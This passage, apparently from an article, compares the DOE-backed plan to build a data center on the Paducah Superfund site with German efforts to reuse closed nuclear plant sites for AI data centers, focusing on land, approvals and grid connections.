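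Fierce Network's *DOE greenlights $100B plan to turn Superfund site into data center* describes Paducah as a listed Superfund site, where the federal government supervises the cleanup of hazardous contamination, in this case from radioactive waste. A nuclear past therefore doesn't have to deter investors. But the US Department of Energy, which is promoting the project, owns the land and has enough of it to build away from the old plant. PreussenElektra, by contrast, would have to persuade a state authority, a grid operator and a local council.

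Paducah also had a more suitable grid connection than any closed reactor. Its enrichment plant could draw around 3 GW, so engineers had designed the lines to bring electricity in. NextEra still plans to upgrade the transmission infrastructure for the 1.8 GW campus and to add 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, according to the US Department of Energy. Since Paducah needs this much work despite once drawing more power than the new campus will, a German developer should not expect to run an AI data center on a power station's old grid connection.
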